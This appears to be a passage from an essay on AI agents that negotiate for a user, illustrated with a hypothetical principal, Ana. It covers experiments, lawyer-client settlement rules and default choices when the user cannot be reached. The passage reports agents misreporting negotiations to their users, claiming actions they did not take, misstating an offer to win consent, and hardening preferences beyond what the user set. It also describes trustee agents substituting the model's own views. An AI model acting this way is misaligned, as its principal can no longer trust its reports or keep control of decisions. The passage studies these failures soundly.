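The gain seems to have come mostly from harder bargaining. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents without one, and usually conceded less each time. In a game about one price, whatever they gained this way came from the other side. Better knowledge of what the user wanted can't explain the gain, because the agents without a user already had that knowledge.

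Neither item-division game showed a significant gain. The payout rose 1.0% when the players divided camping supplies and fell 0.7% when they divided books, hats and balls. Claude Sonnet 5 did significantly worse in both games when it had a user. These games are the closest to Ana's panel, because players do well in them by finding good trades. Consulting Ana might therefore get her a lower parking charge without helping her agent find the trade with Carla.

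It might even hide that trade, because preference hardening was about six times as common when the user took part. The user whose target the agent called "non-negotiable" had told it not to "invent a stricter walk-away line". If Ana's agent declares that Saturday opening is fixed, nobody will offer her anything for it. Ambitious opening offers also correlated more strongly with payout than hardening did (0.39 against 0.08). To be firm for Ana, her agent can open high and still describe her wishes accurately.

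Agents most often misled users by misreporting the negotiation, which happened in about 13% of games. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. In 3.3% of games, an agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. The overall rate of misleading users ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. These behaviours didn't correlate with payout either, so Ana couldn't tell from a good result whether her agent had misled her.

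In one game, an agent told its user that the other side was offering both hats and the ball, and the user approved. The real offer was only the hats. The game software attached the recorded terms to the final request for consent, the agent told the user that the request was for a different allocation, and the user refused. Without the recorded terms, the user would probably have consented to a deal that the other side hadn't offered.

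In a smaller comparison with four of the models, letting users read the whole negotiation didn't make the agents more honest. They misled or pressured users in 13.9% of games when the user could read it and in 13.4% when the user couldn't. Dropping the final consent step cut the rate to 4.3%, and payouts stayed about the same. But this is weak evidence for dropping the step, because an agent that reports less has fewer chances to misreport, and simulated users with complete, fixed preferences have less need to review the final deal than Ana does.

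Bad reporting makes asking less valuable, but asking can still be the better choice. Suppose one report in eight is so misleading that Ana would approve anything. This lowers the average value of asking about the library offer by 0.125 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.25 points, to 13.75, which is still well above the 8 points from accepting.

For Ana, the results favour a thorough briefing before the meeting, since the briefing alone produced about half the gain. When the agent needs her approval, an ordinary program should show her the recorded terms next to what happens if she says no, so that she doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

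### How much control people want to keep

People may want to take part even when it doesn't improve the result. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with bonuses that depended on how well they traded. Each person played three games and had a different kind of AI help in each:

- an adviser, which recommended a move that the person could change
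- a coach, which commented on a move the person had drafted
- a delegate, which made the move itself, with no chance to veto it

A delegate here is an agent that acts alone, not one that follows its principal's stated wishes. All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and participants could choose not to use the help on any turn.

For another game, 44% of participants said they would choose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. One participant liked the adviser because "I still have full control".

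Yet only the delegate seemed to help the groups. Without AI, groups in an earlier experiment captured 53.7% of the possible gains from trade. Access to a delegate added 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a coach and 0.6 for an adviser. Even the delegate's advantage could be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.10).

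Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". People changed 29% of the offers they got from the adviser, and made the trade smaller more often than larger. When they had a coach, they kept their original decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time. Time pressure may explain part of this, because people had 60 seconds each turn to propose a trade, and the AI took about 10 of those seconds to respond.

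Ana should still be involved in her agent's offers. The experiment assigned a value to every chip, so what each person wanted could be calculated, and changing a well-calculated offer usually just made it worse. Nobody has assigned Ana's values, so when she changes an offer, she may be telling her agent something it didn't know.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise called a veto window, in which the agent announces its move and goes ahead unless the user objects in time. This treats silence as a yes. If Ana looks at the message with probability q, and looking costs her the same 3 points, the library offer is worth:

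(1 − p)G − (1 − q)pL − qc

If Ana looks 90% of the time, a veto window is worth 14.3 points, nearly as good as asking her. If she looks 10% of the time, it is worth 8.7, hardly better than accepting without telling her. Fewer than a tenth of the Habermolt users whose agents had given opinions ever revised one, so silence may well mean that nobody looked. A veto window suits a small change to the timetable, but not a deal that might leave Ana much worse off.

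### A lawyer may bargain, but the client settles

A long-standing rule for lawyers separates negotiating a settlement from agreeing to one. The American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) gives the standard American wording: a lawyer "shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter". The lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue the case, but may take steps that the client has implicitly authorised.

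The client can decide in advance. According to the comment on communication published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client what it contains, unless the client has already said that such an offer is acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to accept or reject it. Ana's mandate works the same way. She uses the higher threshold to approve offers in advance and the lower one to reject them.

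Under the comment in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.4*, a lawyer should tell the client about every offer except those the client has clearly ruled out. This includes offers the client seems certain to welcome. This stricter version makes sense if a wrong acceptance is much harder to undo than a wrong refusal. The lawyer should also give the client the facts needed to judge a serious offer, and keep the client informed even after receiving authority to act alone.

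In Connecticut, by contrast, a client's consent to a settlement is implied when an insurer has a contractual duty to defend and compensate the client and the settlement stays within the policy's limits. *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* explains that lawyers in such cases often have to file documents before they can find their clients. In the rule for asking, c is high here, and L is usually low because the insurer pays.

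An AI agent can usually reach its principal far more easily than a lawyer can, so it has less excuse for guessing. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) include adequate requests for the user's input among the duties that legal scholars have proposed for AI assistants.

### When the principal can't be reached

When Ana's phone is off and the panel wants an answer, her agent can *hold* (refuse to commit her and ask the panel to wait), *abstain*, or *decide* on her behalf.

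If the library offer is final, accepting is worth 8 points on average and refusing is worth nothing. When the agent can't ask, it should accept whenever p is below G ÷ (G + L), which is 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. But many offers are still open the next morning, and by then the agent can ask her. If the chance that this offer will still be open is s, waiting is worth 15s points on average, which is better than accepting when s is above 53%.

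The effect of abstaining depends on the panel's rules. If a package needs a majority of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a no. If only the votes cast count, the package may pass without Ana's vote. If it would pass with probability v, abstaining is worth 8v, which is never more than accepting is worth. She might still prefer to abstain if she would object to having taken part in the deal, as people with protected values often do. Abstaining also avoids giving the panel the false impression that she has agreed.

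| Default | When it suits her | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A wrong yes would be costly or permanent, and the offer will probably last | She loses a deal she wanted, and everyone else has to wait |
| Abstain | She cares little about the result, or a great deal about not taking part | A package she would have opposed passes |
| Decide | The loss is small or reversible, and her reasons point clearly one way | The agent substitutes its own judgment for hers |

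Holding delays other people too. If ten agents each hold whenever their principals are busy, the panel may never finish. The agent can make a hold less disruptive by offering provisional agreement, which lapses unless Ana confirms it by a fixed time.

If the agent decides, it needs a standard. Benthall and Shekman describe one from the law on people who act for others, such as trustees and company directors. No contract can cover everything, so the law fills the gaps with duties of loyalty and care. On one economic account, those duties stand in for the terms the two sides would have agreed to if they could have discussed every case. Under this standard, Ana's agent would use the reasons she gave in the interview to infer what instruction she would have added.

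It is riskier for the agent to ask what would be best for her in the long run. The trustees that Fulay and colleagues tested did this. In one version, the value of each vote depended on a weight, α, that the researchers chose:

U = α × short-term welfare + (1 − α) × long-term welfare

Suppose a model scores a yes vote on a parking charge at 30 for Ana in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 60 and 50. The model weights the short term by α and the long term by 1 − α. If α is 0.8, no wins by 58 to 38, but if α is 0.2, yes wins by 62 to 52, so whoever chooses α also decides how she votes.

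The move towards the models' default opinions also varied widely between groups. On contested questions, votes cast on behalf of the invented Republicans matched the model's default 19% of the time when it predicted their choices, and nearly 62% when it gave heavy weight to their long-term interests. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%. For people earning under $50,000, it rose from 54% to 76%, but for those earning over $100,000 it rose only from 73% to 78%.

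So votes changed most for the people whose views differed most from the model's. These people would have the most reason to object to an agent that uses its own judgment when it can't reach them, and they might never notice that it had. Fulay and colleagues argue that users should at least know when a system represents them in this way.

Ana can avoid much of this by choosing the defaults herself before the meeting. She might tell the agent to hold on anything that involves personal data or lasts more than a year, to abstain on the park benches, and to decide on timetable changes of up to half an hour. If it decides something, it should tell her straight away, while the panel may still be willing to reopen the question.
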